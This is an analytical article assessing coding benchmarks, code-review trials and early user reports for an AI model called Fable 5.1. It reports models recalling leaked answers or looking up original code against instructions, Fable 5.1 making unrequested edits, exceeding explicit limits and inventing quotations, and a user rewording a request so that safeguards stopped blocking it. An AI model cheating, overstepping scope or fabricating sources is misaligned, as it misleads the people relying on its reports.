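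Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, the highest of the models Proximal tested, and led Opus 5 by 0.05 and Fable 5 by 0.09. Anthropic gave no margin of error and the test had only 34 tasks, but Fable 5.1 came first on 22 of the 33 tasks where every model got a score, so it beat Opus 5 on at least those 22. If the two models were equally good, that would happen only about 4% of the time. The median task score also rose from 0.41 for Fable 5 to 0.56 for Fable 5.1, so the improvement was not confined to a few tasks.

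Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5.1 failed outright least often, in 5% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 5 and 8% for Fable 5. That is about 9, 10 and 14 failures in 170 attempts, so the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is negligible. Anthropic's better evidence of Fable 5.1's reliability is that Opus 5 could match its best results on some tasks but fell short more often on tasks of medium difficulty.

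CursorBench is a benchmark from Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. According to Epoch AI, its tasks come from real sessions in the editor, are ambiguous and involve several files. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, a commentary on the benchmark, points out that the tasks have short descriptions but long solutions. Some tasks involve editing code, and others involve explaining a codebase, finding a bug, or planning or reviewing a change. Cursor reports a correctness score and the average number of steps for each model and effort setting. It reports that Fable 5 averaged 72 steps per task at max effort on version 3.2.

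Cursor ran all the models itself in its own harness, which makes CursorBench a fairer comparison than most. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4%, which is 2.9 points above Fable 5, 3.4 above Opus 5 and 6.2 above Sol. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful but gives no margin of error, so it's unclear whether the leads of about three points over Fable 5 and Opus 5 are meaningful.

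### Why the gains are uneven

The most obvious possible explanation for the small gains is a ceiling effect. When a model already solves 80% of the tasks, the same advance in ability produces a smaller gain in points. One way to adjust for this is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 50%. The table compares odds on the benchmarks that report a percentage for both models, except FrontierCode, where the scope check distorts the comparison. It includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 as an example of a large gain.

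| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 54.1% | 54.7% | 2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 81.2% | 8% |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 70.5% | 73.4% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 86.6% | 89.1% | 26% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 55.8% | 74% |

The adjustment narrows the differences but does not remove them. The Multimodal result is especially hard to explain with a ceiling, because Opus 5 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score there may be limited by how well it reads images, which has little to do with long programming work. SWE-bench Pro is different because its broken tasks create a ceiling that the odds do not account for. Three Claude models scored within two points of each other, as one would expect near such a ceiling.

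Leaked answers probably contribute to the close scores on SWE-bench Pro as well. If all the Claude models remember or can look up the same solutions, their scores will be high and close together. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 does this on other tests of real projects. Hacker News' *Claude Fable 5* reports that testers confirmed 29 cases of cheating, and in 28 of them the model had recalled the answer from its training. But leaks cannot be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 also seems to have no lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE, where Datacurve wrote every task from scratch.

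The remaining possibility is that Fable 5.1 improved mainly on long work, which benchmarks of short tasks cannot measure. FrontierSWE v2 supports this, and the next version of CursorBench, 4.0, adds modest support. It added long tasks, and the average number of steps rose from 78 to 106 for Opus 5 and from 48 to 99 for Sol. At max effort, Cursor lists Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, Opus 5 at 46.6% and Sol at 41.7%, with no entry for Fable 5. Fable 5.1's lead grew from 3.4 to 5.2 points over Opus 5 and from 6.2 to 10.1 points over Sol, partly because scores moved closer to 50%. Measured in odds, its lead grew from 18% to 23% over Opus 5 and from 35% to 50% over Sol.

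DeepSWE is the main evidence against this explanation. Its solutions are long, yet Fable 5.1 appears to have done no better than Opus 5. If Anthropic's account is right, though, Fable 5.1 lost points on both DeepSWE and FrontierCode by doing more than the task required. A benchmark with a fixed definition of the right answer penalises this habit. The habit may do less harm, or even help, on a 20-hour job where the agent has to find and handle problems nobody listed.

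These results probably have several causes. Broken tasks and leaked answers explain most of the tiny gain on SWE-bench Pro, and unrequested edits explain the loss on FrontierCode. For CursorBench, the most likely explanation is that the model improved mainly on longer work, but the evidence for this is moderate. The long benchmarks are also newer and have lower scores, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of fresh tasks and more room to improve.

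An outside comparison by Snorkel AI also found little difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on 27 coding tasks. Both models solved 18 of the tasks, Opus 5 alone solved five, Fable 5.1 alone solved two, and neither solved the other two. Opus 5's lead could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that Fable 5.1 is generally more dependable.

### Comparing scores from different launch tables

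Sol's standing against Fable 5.1 depends heavily on the benchmark. Sol trails by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and apparently leads by about five on DeepSWE. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, according to The Decoder. A company can therefore change which model appears to be ahead by choosing which of the two tests to put in its launch table.

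A rival's figure may also come from a different harness. On FrontierCode, models run in harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex or Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The testers quoted in Hacker News' *Claude Fable 5* were disappointed with Fable 5 in Claude Code, but in Cursor it solved five security cases that no other combination of model and harness had solved. FrontierSWE v2 and CursorBench use one harness for every model, so they are the most reliable of the five benchmarks for comparing Fable 5.1 with Sol. Fable 5.1 leads on both.

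However, Cursor has an interest in the results because it sells its own coding model, Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Composer 2.5 came third behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on independent benchmarks but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Cursor also disclosed that xAI's Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage because its training data accidentally included a copy of Cursor's code. Neither problem gives Cursor an obvious reason to favour Fable 5.1 over Fable 5 or Opus 5, so the comparison among the Claude models is probably sound.

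CursorBench scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on version 3.1, according to Cursor, and 70.5% on version 3.2. Fable 5.1's 73.4% is a gain of 2.9 points over the version 3.2 score, but comparing it with the version 3.1 score would show a gain of only half a point.

Even scores for the same model on the same benchmark can change between reports. In July, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* scored Opus 5 at 26.2% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, and Anthropic's September table gives 26.9%. Opus 5's CursorBench score stayed at 70%. A new run or a revised leaderboard could explain the 0.7-point change. A change of that size matters because it is more than half of Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro.

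Fallbacks can change scores by a similar amount. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on its own set of benchmarks with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Fable 5.1 scored 67.87% on the overall index, or 66.85% when Vals AI counted every task with a fallback as a failure. On SRE Bench, where fallbacks occurred in 195 of 262 tasks, counting them as failures lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%.

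## ProgramBench: building whole programs, alone and in teams

In ProgramBench, an agent starts with no code and has to write a complete program, whereas most tasks in the previous three benchmarks start from existing software. Of Anthropic's benchmarks, it comes closest to testing the claim about whole applications. On average, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests for each program, slightly more than Fable 5 and Opus 5. It seems to have passed every test on very few programs.

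Researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released *ProgramBench* in May 2026 (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 200 tasks, each based on an open-source command-line program.

### What the agent gets and what it must produce

The agent gets a compiled program and its user documentation. It has to write new source code that behaves the same way, plus a script that builds it. It can use any programming language and organise the code in any way, because the tests only run the finished program.

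The agent can run the original program any number of times, but file permissions stop it from reading the program's contents and working backwards to the code. It also has no internet access. In a separate experiment with internet access, the researchers told the models not to look up the original code, but a panel of AI judges still flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking it up.

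The median original program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files. The smallest has 212 lines and the largest about 2.7 million. The programs include small tools such as jq, which searches and reshapes data, and very large ones such as the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The researchers guess that an average task would take a person or team days, perhaps weeks or months, but they did not test this.

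### One task from start to finish

One of the medium-difficulty tasks is zstd, a tool that compresses files. The agent starts in a folder with the zstd program, its documentation and any sample files that it could not reasonably make itself. After reading the documentation, it might compress a text file and restore it, try each option, then give zstd a damaged file and note the error message.

The agent then picks a language, plans the code and writes it. It can run its version and the original on the same inputs to look for differences. Earlier Claude models alternated between experimenting and writing, while GPT-5.4 experimented first and then wrote nearly all its code in one step. The agent never sees the hidden tests, so it has to judge for itself when the copy is good enough.

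Once the agent stops, the grader deletes any copies of the original zstd, runs the agent's script and starts the tests. One test compresses 4,096 random bytes and has the new program check the compressed file. This check should succeed. The test then overwrites the file's middle byte with a fixed value and repeats the check. The new program passes if it now reports an error.

This test accepts any compression method that can detect the damage. But about once in 256 runs, the middle byte will already have the fixed value, so nothing changes and even the real zstd fails.

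### How good the tests are

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 80% of the tests, and the rest came from the projects' own test suites. The agent could see the source code and kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier tests had not run. The researchers discarded tests that the original program did not pass reliably and tests that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests.

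The tests run 79.7% of a program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage is lower for some of the largest programs, including FFmpeg at 46.7%, so a copy of FFmpeg could lack many features and still pass.

Some tests may also be unreasonably hard. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post from May, reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. Yang and colleagues had found no such cases when they audited all 200 tasks. The post also suggests weighting the tests, since a rarely used option currently counts as much as a main feature.

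### Fable 5.1's results

Anthropic used the researchers' harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. Under its standard settings, Anthropic ran the model at max effort and averaged the results over five attempts. It removed the original six-hour time limit and dropped 34 tasks on which the original program failed more than 10% of the tests. For the remaining 166 tasks, it counted only the tests that the original program passed.

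| Model | Average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 87.6% |
| Fable 5 | 86.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.4% |

Anthropic gave no margin of error and no score for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the researchers' own runs in May, Opus 4.6 had the best average, 52%. The models have improved since then, although some of the rise in scores may come from Anthropic's changes to the task set and the time limit.

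The comparison with Fable 5 is hard to interpret. Fable 5's original safeguards blocked this kind of task, and a chart in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows it with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Anthropic does not explain how it later obtained Fable 5's score of 86.3%. If the original safeguards were on, much of that score reflects Opus 4.8's work. The fallbacks in Fable 5.1's runs were probably too brief to affect its score much.

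If the 86.3% does reflect Fable 5's own work, it counts against the idea that Fable 5.1 improved mainly on long tasks. ProgramBench tasks are long, yet the odds of passing a test rose by only 12%, compared with 74% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This may be because many of the remaining failures involve behaviour that an agent is unlikely to discover, which would limit how much a better model could raise the score.

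Fable 5.1's 87.6% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of programs finished. A copy that passed 87.6% of a 770-test suite would still fail about 95 tests. Yang and colleagues use a much stricter main measure, the share of programs that pass every test, and none of the nine models they tested completed a program. They warn that the average is useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

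Fable 5.1 appears to have scored 7% on the strict measure in Vals AI's run at max effort, which put it third of 66 models. The reported error of 1.81 points matches 14 successes in 200 tasks. Even if all 34 tasks that Anthropic dropped were impossible, excluding them would raise the score to only 8.4% (14 of 166).

### Why Anthropic lists it under long context

Anthropic put ProgramBench in the long-context part of its system card because some of Fable 5.1's runs filled the one-million-token context window. The code alone would rarely fill it, since a program of median size, at roughly ten tokens a line, would take up less than a tenth of the window. The rest of the transcript is the model's reasoning, its experiments and earlier drafts of the code. To do well, the model has to use what it learned from an experiment hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

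The score combines the use of old information with several other skills, such as choosing good experiments and designing the code. A model could therefore do well because it is a good programmer, even if its use of old information gets worse late in a run. Anthropic did not report how the pass rate changed as the transcript grew.

### What a team of agents gains

Anthropic also compared a single Fable 5.1 agent with two kinds of team. In one, five agents have the same role and have to agree on who does what. In the other, a lead agent directs subagents and can keep working while they do their part.

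| | Five-agent team | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Five | As many as the lead starts |
| Who sees the full task | All five | Only the lead |
| Speed | Twice as fast as one agent to an average score of 60% | Faster than one agent, but by less |
| Final score | Lower than with subagents | Highest of the three set-ups |
| Tokens to reach a given score | More than one agent | More than one agent |

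Each agent in the five-agent team works on its own copy of the project and shares code through Git, a system that records changes. Git can usually combine changes to different parts of a project automatically, but if two agents edit the same lines, one of them has to resolve the conflict. The agents can also message each other. A message arrives after the recipient's next tool result, and an agent that needs an answer can stop and wait for one.

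A subagent sees only the lead's instructions, so it will miss any requirement the lead leaves out. Once it finishes, it stays idle until the lead gives it more work. The lead can check what its subagents are doing and delete any it no longer needs.

Five agents reached a score of 60% in half the time a single agent took, but if all five worked throughout, they used 2.5 times as much agent time in total. That score is also well below the 87.6% that a single agent eventually reached. Early on, the agents can probably work on separate commands without getting in each other's way. The remaining failures may be harder to divide up because fixing them can mean changing code that several parts of the program share.

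Anthropic calculated these times rather than timing the runs directly. It converted each agent's tokens into time at fixed speeds, then added the time its commands took to run and any time it spent waiting for another agent. This makes the comparison between set-ups fair, but a customer's actual wait would also depend on how busy Anthropic's servers were.

It is less clear why the lead agent with subagents got the highest final score. Each agent could use up to one million tokens, so a team had a much larger total budget than one agent. The higher score could come from better organisation or just from more work. Comparing the team with the best of several independent attempts that together use as many tokens as the team would help separate the two. Yang and colleagues note that on earlier coding benchmarks, teams did not consistently do better than a well-tuned single agent.

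Teams of agents had built large programs before Fable 5.1. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from February 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The experiment shows that a team of agents can produce a large, working program, but it was a single project, and a compiler has an unusually precise specification.

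ProgramBench may also suit teams unusually well because many command-line tools consist of largely independent commands. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models can do in risky areas, found that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work. It says this matters for larger software projects. A team's advantage could therefore be smaller on an application whose parts all use the same accounts, data and screens.

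### How far this supports the claim about whole applications

ProgramBench is good evidence that Fable 5.1 can turn a precise specification into a large, mostly working program without help, but much weaker evidence that the model can take an ordinary application from idea to finished product.

The biggest difference is in the requirements. In ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program to see exactly what should happen when, for example, a user enters a negative number. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager, but a product manager may not know the answer or may give a different one later. The original program's developers have also already decided which features are worth having. An agent building a new application has to make some of those decisions itself or ask about them, and it may not find out that it guessed wrong until people start using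 the application.

The models may also have seen the original code in training, since all the programs are open source and many are famous. The researchers tested for this by making models write in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but rose for the three GPT models. The drop could mean that the Opus models had been relying on memory, but they may also have had to give up a language that suited them better. Fable 5.1 has no similar result, so it is hard to say how much memory helped it.

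The tests leave out a lot that matters in an application. A few of the programs draw menus in the terminal, but none needs the visual design of a website or phone app. The tests also do not measure security, memory use or speed, so a copy could be much slower than the original and get the same score. Reviewers who built applications with Fable 5.1 looked at some of these things, though on far fewer projects.

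The benchmark also doesn't test what happens after the first version, when users change their minds and someone has to alter the code. The researchers found that earlier models' more successful copies had a median of three files, compared with 15 for the originals, and fewer but longer functions. The code was not necessarily worse, because a shorter program can be easier to understand, but changing one feature is riskier when everything is in the same file.

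Yang made a similar point in an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). He said a score of 80% would be meaningful even if a model wrote everything in Python in single files, but people could reasonably ask for more. One test would be to give the finished code to another developer, ask for a new feature, and see how much of the program they had to rewrite.

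## Code review: CodeRabbit's test on 45 tasks

The benchmarks so far mostly had Fable 5.1 write code. Reviewing code is a separate skill, and it matters more as agents write more of the code. The code-review company CodeRabbit ran the most detailed public trial of Fable 5.1 as a reviewer. On launch day, Flores and Vijay reported that the model found almost exactly as many known problems as Fable 5 and made a third fewer comments, but took about 50% longer.

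### How the trial worked

CodeRabbit tests models on pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they are added to a project. The 45 tasks contained 105 known issues. According to CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), the company takes its test issues from verified problems in real open-source pull requests.

CodeRabbit tested the model together with its own software, which checks the model's comments, removes duplicates and filters out weak ones. A judge then marked each remaining comment as valid or not. CodeRabbit did not say whether the judge was a person or a model.

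An issue counts towards recall if at least one valid comment covers it, while precision is the share of comments remaining after filtering that are valid. Suppose a code change has two known issues and a reviewer has five comments remaining, of which two correctly describe the same issue and three are wrong. Recall is one in two and precision is two in five. Without the repeated comment, recall would be the same but precision would fall to one in four, so a reviewer can raise its precision by repeating a valid comment.

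### Fewer comments, but also fewer valid ones

CodeRabbit ran Fable 5.1 at two reasoning settings and recommended the lower one. The valid and invalid counts below come from multiplying the number of comments by the precision.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, lower reasoning | Fable 5.1, higher reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known issues found | 65 of 105 | 64 of 105 | 60 of 105 |
| Recall | 61.9% | 61.0% | 57.1% |
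| Precision | 32.8% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Comments | 253 | 166 | 165 |
| Valid comments | about 83 | about 62 | about 60 |
| Invalid comments | about 170 | about 104 | about 105 |
| Nitpicks (counted separately) | 265 | 79 | 88 |
| Average time per task | 12 min 32 s | 18 min 38 s | 21 min 36 s |

At the lower setting, Fable 5.1 made 87 fewer comments than Fable 5, with about 66 fewer invalid comments and 21 fewer valid ones. It made about 1.7 invalid comments for every valid one, compared with two for Fable 5. Nitpicks, or low-priority remarks, fell more, from about six per task to fewer than two.

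The missing 21 valid comments may matter little, depending on what the judge counted as valid. In its Opus 5 review, CodeRabbit defined precision as the share of comments that hit their target issue. If the same rule applied here, Fable 5's 83 valid comments all concerned the 65 issues it found, so many were probably repeats that a developer could do without. Fable 5.1's results fit this reading. It made 62 valid comments and found 64 issues at the lower setting, and made 60 valid comments and found 60 issues at the higher one. If the judge had also credited real bugs outside the list, it would probably have marked more comments valid. But if only listed issues counted, correct comments about other bugs were marked invalid, and the share of useful comments may be higher than 37.3%.

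Fable 5.1 made 70% fewer nitpicks, and may have missed some real issues as a result. Flores and Vijay (2026), in *Fable 5 review*, reported that Fable 5 found 74 of the 105 issues when every type of comment counted, including nine that came up only in nitpicks or other comments outside the main count. CodeRabbit published no equivalent figure for Fable 5.1.

### How much of the change came from the model

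The one-issue difference in recall is too small to be meaningful. With 105 issues, each recall figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and probably more because issues in the same pull request are not independent. The 4.5-point gain in precision is only about one standard error, so it could also be due to chance.

The fall in comments is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may not be due to the model. CodeRabbit tested Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and updated its review software in between. Flores and Vijay warned that the comparison shows only the direction of the change. Stricter filtering could have produced much of the same improvement with the old model.

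These figures are unstable. The precision of CodeRabbit's usual mix of models fell from 39.8% in its report of 9 July to 35.2% in its report of 24 July. The mix, the issues or the software may have changed, but the difference is as large as Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5. CodeRabbit did not publish a September result for the usual mix, which would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

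The result also looks less impressive beside that of the older Opus 4.8, which in June found 66 of the same 105 issues with a precision of 35.5%. Fable 5.1 did about equally well at twice the price per token. CodeRabbit recommended Fable 5.1 for complex changes, where missing a problem is worse than waiting, and a faster and more precise setup for routine pull requests. Other companies can reasonably weigh these trade-offs differently, and Cognition moved its code review to Fable 5.1.

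### Why more reasoning did not help

At the higher setting, Fable 5.1 took about three minutes longer per task and found four fewer issues. A difference of four issues out of 105 could easily be chance, so the trial isn't good evidence that extra reasoning makes reviews worse, though it does suggest that any benefit is small. Flores and Vijay saw improvement on some difficult cases, but too few to support a general claim.

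CodeRabbit found no consistent benefit from higher effort with Opus 5 either. Its default setting, medium, found the most issues across all comment types, while the extra-high setting gave the most precise main comments. Fable 5.1's FrontierCode scores also fell at higher effort, but that was probably because it made unrequested edits, which it cannot do as a reviewer.

A likely reason is that the model had little chance to gather more information. It made 92 calls for the 45 tasks at each setting, about two per task, so the extra time apparently went into thinking longer about much the same material. If a bug depends on how another file uses the changed function, a reviewer that has not seen that file can only guess. OpenAI found that its code reviewer had better recall and precision when it could search the whole repository and run code.

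Results from the delivery company DoorDash also suggest that the set-up matters a lot. On DoorDash's own set of 105 cases, its production system, which paired two Claude models as a "scout" and a reviewer, found 504 real problems. GPT-5.5 without a scout found 164. The models differed as well as the set-up, so the gap can't all be attributed to the scout. Fable 5, as the reviewer with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 as its scout, had the highest recall when serious problems counted for more. Fable 5.1 might therefore do better in a system that gives it more help than CodeRabbit's did.

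### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

CodeRabbit also published figures for Fable 5.1's two main rivals at launch, both from July.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7% (69 of 99) | 31.6% | 231, before filtering |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.0% (64 of 105) | 37.3% | 166 |
| Opus 5 | 55.2% (of about 100) | 39.3% | 166 |

In CodeRabbit's figures, Sol found the most problems, Opus 5 made the most precise comments, and Fable 5.1 was between them on both measures. These results are not directly comparable because the test was different for each model. The Opus 5 figures are averages of three runs at extra-high effort. Sol's comment count is from before CodeRabbit's filtering, while the other two are from after it. *GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* (Flores and Vijay, 2026) also describes the Sol run as adding Sol to CodeRabbit's usual mix of models, so other models may have found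 some of the 69 issues.

Comparing each model with CodeRabbit's usual mix at the time is somewhat fairer. Sol's recall was 7.4 points above the mix and Opus 5's was 5.9 points below it. This makes it more likely that Sol really finds more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has no such comparison, so its position between them is a guess.

### The Snake arena

CodeRabbit tested Fable 5.1's coding separately, and the review figures don't include those results. In one of the harder coding tests, the model had to turn a single-player Snake game into an arena where five computer-controlled snakes compete on a 20 × 20 board while people watch.

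Each snake needed its own strategy, and the game had to follow the full rules of Battlesnake, an existing programming contest. The same game engine had to run in a web browser and at the command line, and both versions had to produce the same match from the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Automated tests could then play hundreds of matches and check that no strategy was too strong.

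Most models CodeRabbit tried struggled with the balance. Their matches often ended after 50 to 100 turns because one snake dominated or the snakes died too quickly. CodeRabbit's recorded match with Fable 5.1 reached turn 793 with two snakes still alive. Fable 5.1 also added a display of what each snake was trying to do, which Flores and Vijay had not seen another model do in this kind of task.

This is a good example of a model replacing the core of an existing program while keeping two versions of it consistent. But one long match is weak evidence that the game is balanced, because five cautious snakes could survive for hundreds of turns even if the same one nearly always won. Win rates over the hundreds of test matches would show whether it is balanced, but CodeRabbit did not report them. The original game was also small, so the task did not test whether the model could navigate a large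 codebase.

Flores and Vijay also gave Fable 5.1 some deliberately vague instructions. Their impression, for which CodeRabbit gave no count, was that it did what they asked and stopped, whereas earlier Anthropic models tended to expand the work. This is hard to reconcile with the FrontierCode result, although a model can avoid adding whole features and still make small stray edits.

### Reviewing a whole codebase

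CodeRabbit's test provides almost no evidence of how well Fable 5.1 reviews an entire codebase, and little other public evidence exists. Without a pull request to show which lines have changed, the reviewer has to choose where to look among thousands of files and notice when two distant pieces of code conflict. Precision could also be lower, because CodeRabbit chose changes that contained known issues, and most code in a mature project has fewer bugs. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large codebase.

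According to TechSpot, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 is better at "reviewing code across an application", but the system card has no code review benchmark. Most of the available evidence is about security flaws, which are only part of what a reviewer looks for, and much of it comes from other Claude models.

#### Claude Security

Anthropic's Claude Security product scans codebases for vulnerabilities. It moved to Mythos 5 in August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and was running on Mythos 5.1 by the September launch. Customers get the findings without direct access to the model, and a person has to approve every patch.

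Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes the current version. A customer connects up to eight repositories, and the product writes a threat model, an account of who might attack the software and what they could reach. The first scan follows data between files and repositories and takes minutes or hours. The model then challenges its own findings before the customer sees them. Later scans focus on new changes.

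The guide advises customers with large repositories to scan selected folders, although the model can still read the rest of the code. It also warns that two scans of the same code can give different results, so one may miss a flaw that the other would find. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product focuses on high-severity vulnerabilities, so it is not a general reviewer of design or ordinary bugs. Neither page gives recall or precision figures.

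Nathan Hunstad, director of security at Vanta, a software company and customer, said the product found several logic flaws that Vanta's other tools had missed. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as adding that the findings matched Vanta's priorities once the team had written its own risk policy into the threat model. His account does not include how many findings were wrong or how many flaws the scan missed.

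#### Scans of open-source projects

The best figures on precision come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 37.3% in CodeRabbit's trial, because a security firm can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it, while the value of a review comment may be a matter of opinion. The firms also gave priority to findings that looked serious, and their count of real flaws includes some that were already known or that the project is unlikely to fix.

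These results cover several Claude models, including the older Mythos Preview, with no separate figure for Mythos 5.1. They also say nothing about recall.

Checking findings takes longer than producing them. Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 when it opened a free scanning service to open-source projects on 8 October, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the following weeks, it added almost 9,000 candidates but reviewed only a few hundred more.

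Project maintainers face the same problem. On 5 November, the service sent the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, a single report with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. It rated one vulnerability as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Almost two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had not yet analysed the ordinary bugs. Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the service uses.

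#### Evidence on what the model misses

Two of Anthropic's security tests come closer to measuring recall. In one, the model gets a starting point in an open-source program and has to find a flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. These differences could be due to chance, so the test provides no evidence that Mythos 5.1 is better at finding flaws than the cheaper Opus 5. The model also has to find only one flaw per starting point, which is much easier than finding every flaw in a codebase.

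The other test is called CVE Rediscovery, after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.1 at 78.3% and its successor, Mythos 5.2, at 89.6%. Judging by the name, models have to find known flaws again, so the score would be a kind of recall. But it is hard to predict from the score how well a model would do on a whole codebase without knowing how much code it had to search in the test and what hints it had.

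#### A general review of one project

The public example closest to an ordinary codebase review used Fable 5. *First impressions of Claude Fable* describes how the creator of the database rqlite asked the model to review all the project's core code. The safeguards blocked the first request, which mentioned looking for potential bugs, and Opus 4.8 took over. A second request, to look for "potential improvements" one package at a time, went through. Most of the problems Fable 5 found were harmless or unlikely to occur, but one was a serious bug in the part of the database that reports changes to other systems. A new release of rqlite came mostly from this work.

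Fable 5.1's safeguards allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so the first request would probably succeed now. One serious bug made the review worth doing, but the maintainer still had to pick it out from the minor findings. Working through one package at a time makes a large codebase manageable but can miss bugs that involve several packages.

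## What developers reported in the first weeks

Developers who tried Fable 5.1 on their own work could judge what benchmarks leave out, such as whether a finished application looked good or whether they could follow what an agent had done overnight. Most liked the model, but few counted its failures, and nearly all wrote within days of the launch, which is too early to know whether the code was easy to maintain.

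### Every's week with the model

The most detailed account comes from Every, a media company that also makes software. Its staff used the model for about a week before launch. Anthropic had no input on the review, but its launch material quotes Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. Shipper called the model "an obvious upgrade" for people who use Opus every day.

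The main coding test was to rebuild Proof, Every's document editor, from scratch with a single prompt. Fable 5 had passed it in June. Fable 5.1 also produced a working version on the first attempt, and Kieran Klaassen, who ran the test, thought it was better than Fable 5's, with more depth, more style and useful details he had not asked for.

Both models passed, so the comparison depends on Klaassen's opinion. Every did not publish a feature list or bug count for either version. The extra details he liked resemble the unrequested edits that lowered Fable 5.1's score on FrontierCode.

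Mike Taylor, another tester, had the model move a blog off the website builder Webflow with one prompt. He then asked for a version of a Stanford simulation in which AI characters live in a small town. The model built it in one attempt, with 25 characters who had memories and daily routines and spread news of a party and a mayoral race. It did less well on an app that replaces forms with a conversation led by an AI interviewer. The conversation worked, but the app looked generic, in purple on black, and left large parts of the screen empty. It also showed a stray "false" below the controls, which a person would notice at once but automated tests could easily miss.

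Every's review of Fable 5.1 gives no score on Senior Engineer, Every's own coding benchmark. In June, according to Every's *Vibe Check*, Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100, near the range of the human engineers who had taken the test. Opus 4.8 scored 63 and GPT-5.5 scored 62. A score for Fable 5.1 might not have shown much, because Fable 5 had left little room for improvement.

#### How long the runs were

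Every's review of Fable 5.1 opens with a stronger claim than its details support. It calls the model more powerful than Fable 5 and describes runs that last for days on coding problems Fable 5 could not solve. In the coding section, however, Every reports that Fable 5.1 does what Fable 5 did and is easier to work with, and it concludes that Fable 5.1 handles long jobs as well as Fable 5. The clearest example of coding work that Fable 5 could not do is security work, which Fable 5's safeguards had redirected to Opus 4.8. The longest sessions with a stated length are Klaassen's, which ran for "like a day at a time" at the extra-high setting.

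Klaassen also used the model in a workflow where it plans, writes, reviews and tests code without a person involved. By the end of the week, he had added instructions tailored to Fable 5.1, so someone using the model without them might get worse results. Shipper gave it very large programming jobs, and his Claude Code made about five times as many requests a day as before. This shows he trusted it with more work, though he still used ChatGPT far more for everyday tasks.

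Marcus Moretti, who tested the model in Every's Slack assistant, warned that it can do worse than Opus 5 on tasks with many tool calls. This is surprising because others left the model running all day. The settings may explain the difference, since Moretti ran it at medium effort with instructions written for Opus 5, while Klaassen's longest runs were at extra-high effort.

#### The faults Every found

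The model often ignored explicit limits. It wrote 1,288 words when the cap was 1,000, listed eight themes when Taylor had asked for three to six, and supplied 43 quotations when he had asked for 8 to 12. It also returned a web page when he wanted plain markdown. On the same tasks, Opus 5 stayed within every limit but timed out twice. These were consulting and writing tasks, but programmers also set limits, such as which files an agent may change.

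Claude Fable 5.1 invented some quotations. On one task, five of the 27 that Every could check did not appear in the source. A coding agent that did the same might make up an error message or test result, and a developer could easily overlook the error in a summary of a day's work.

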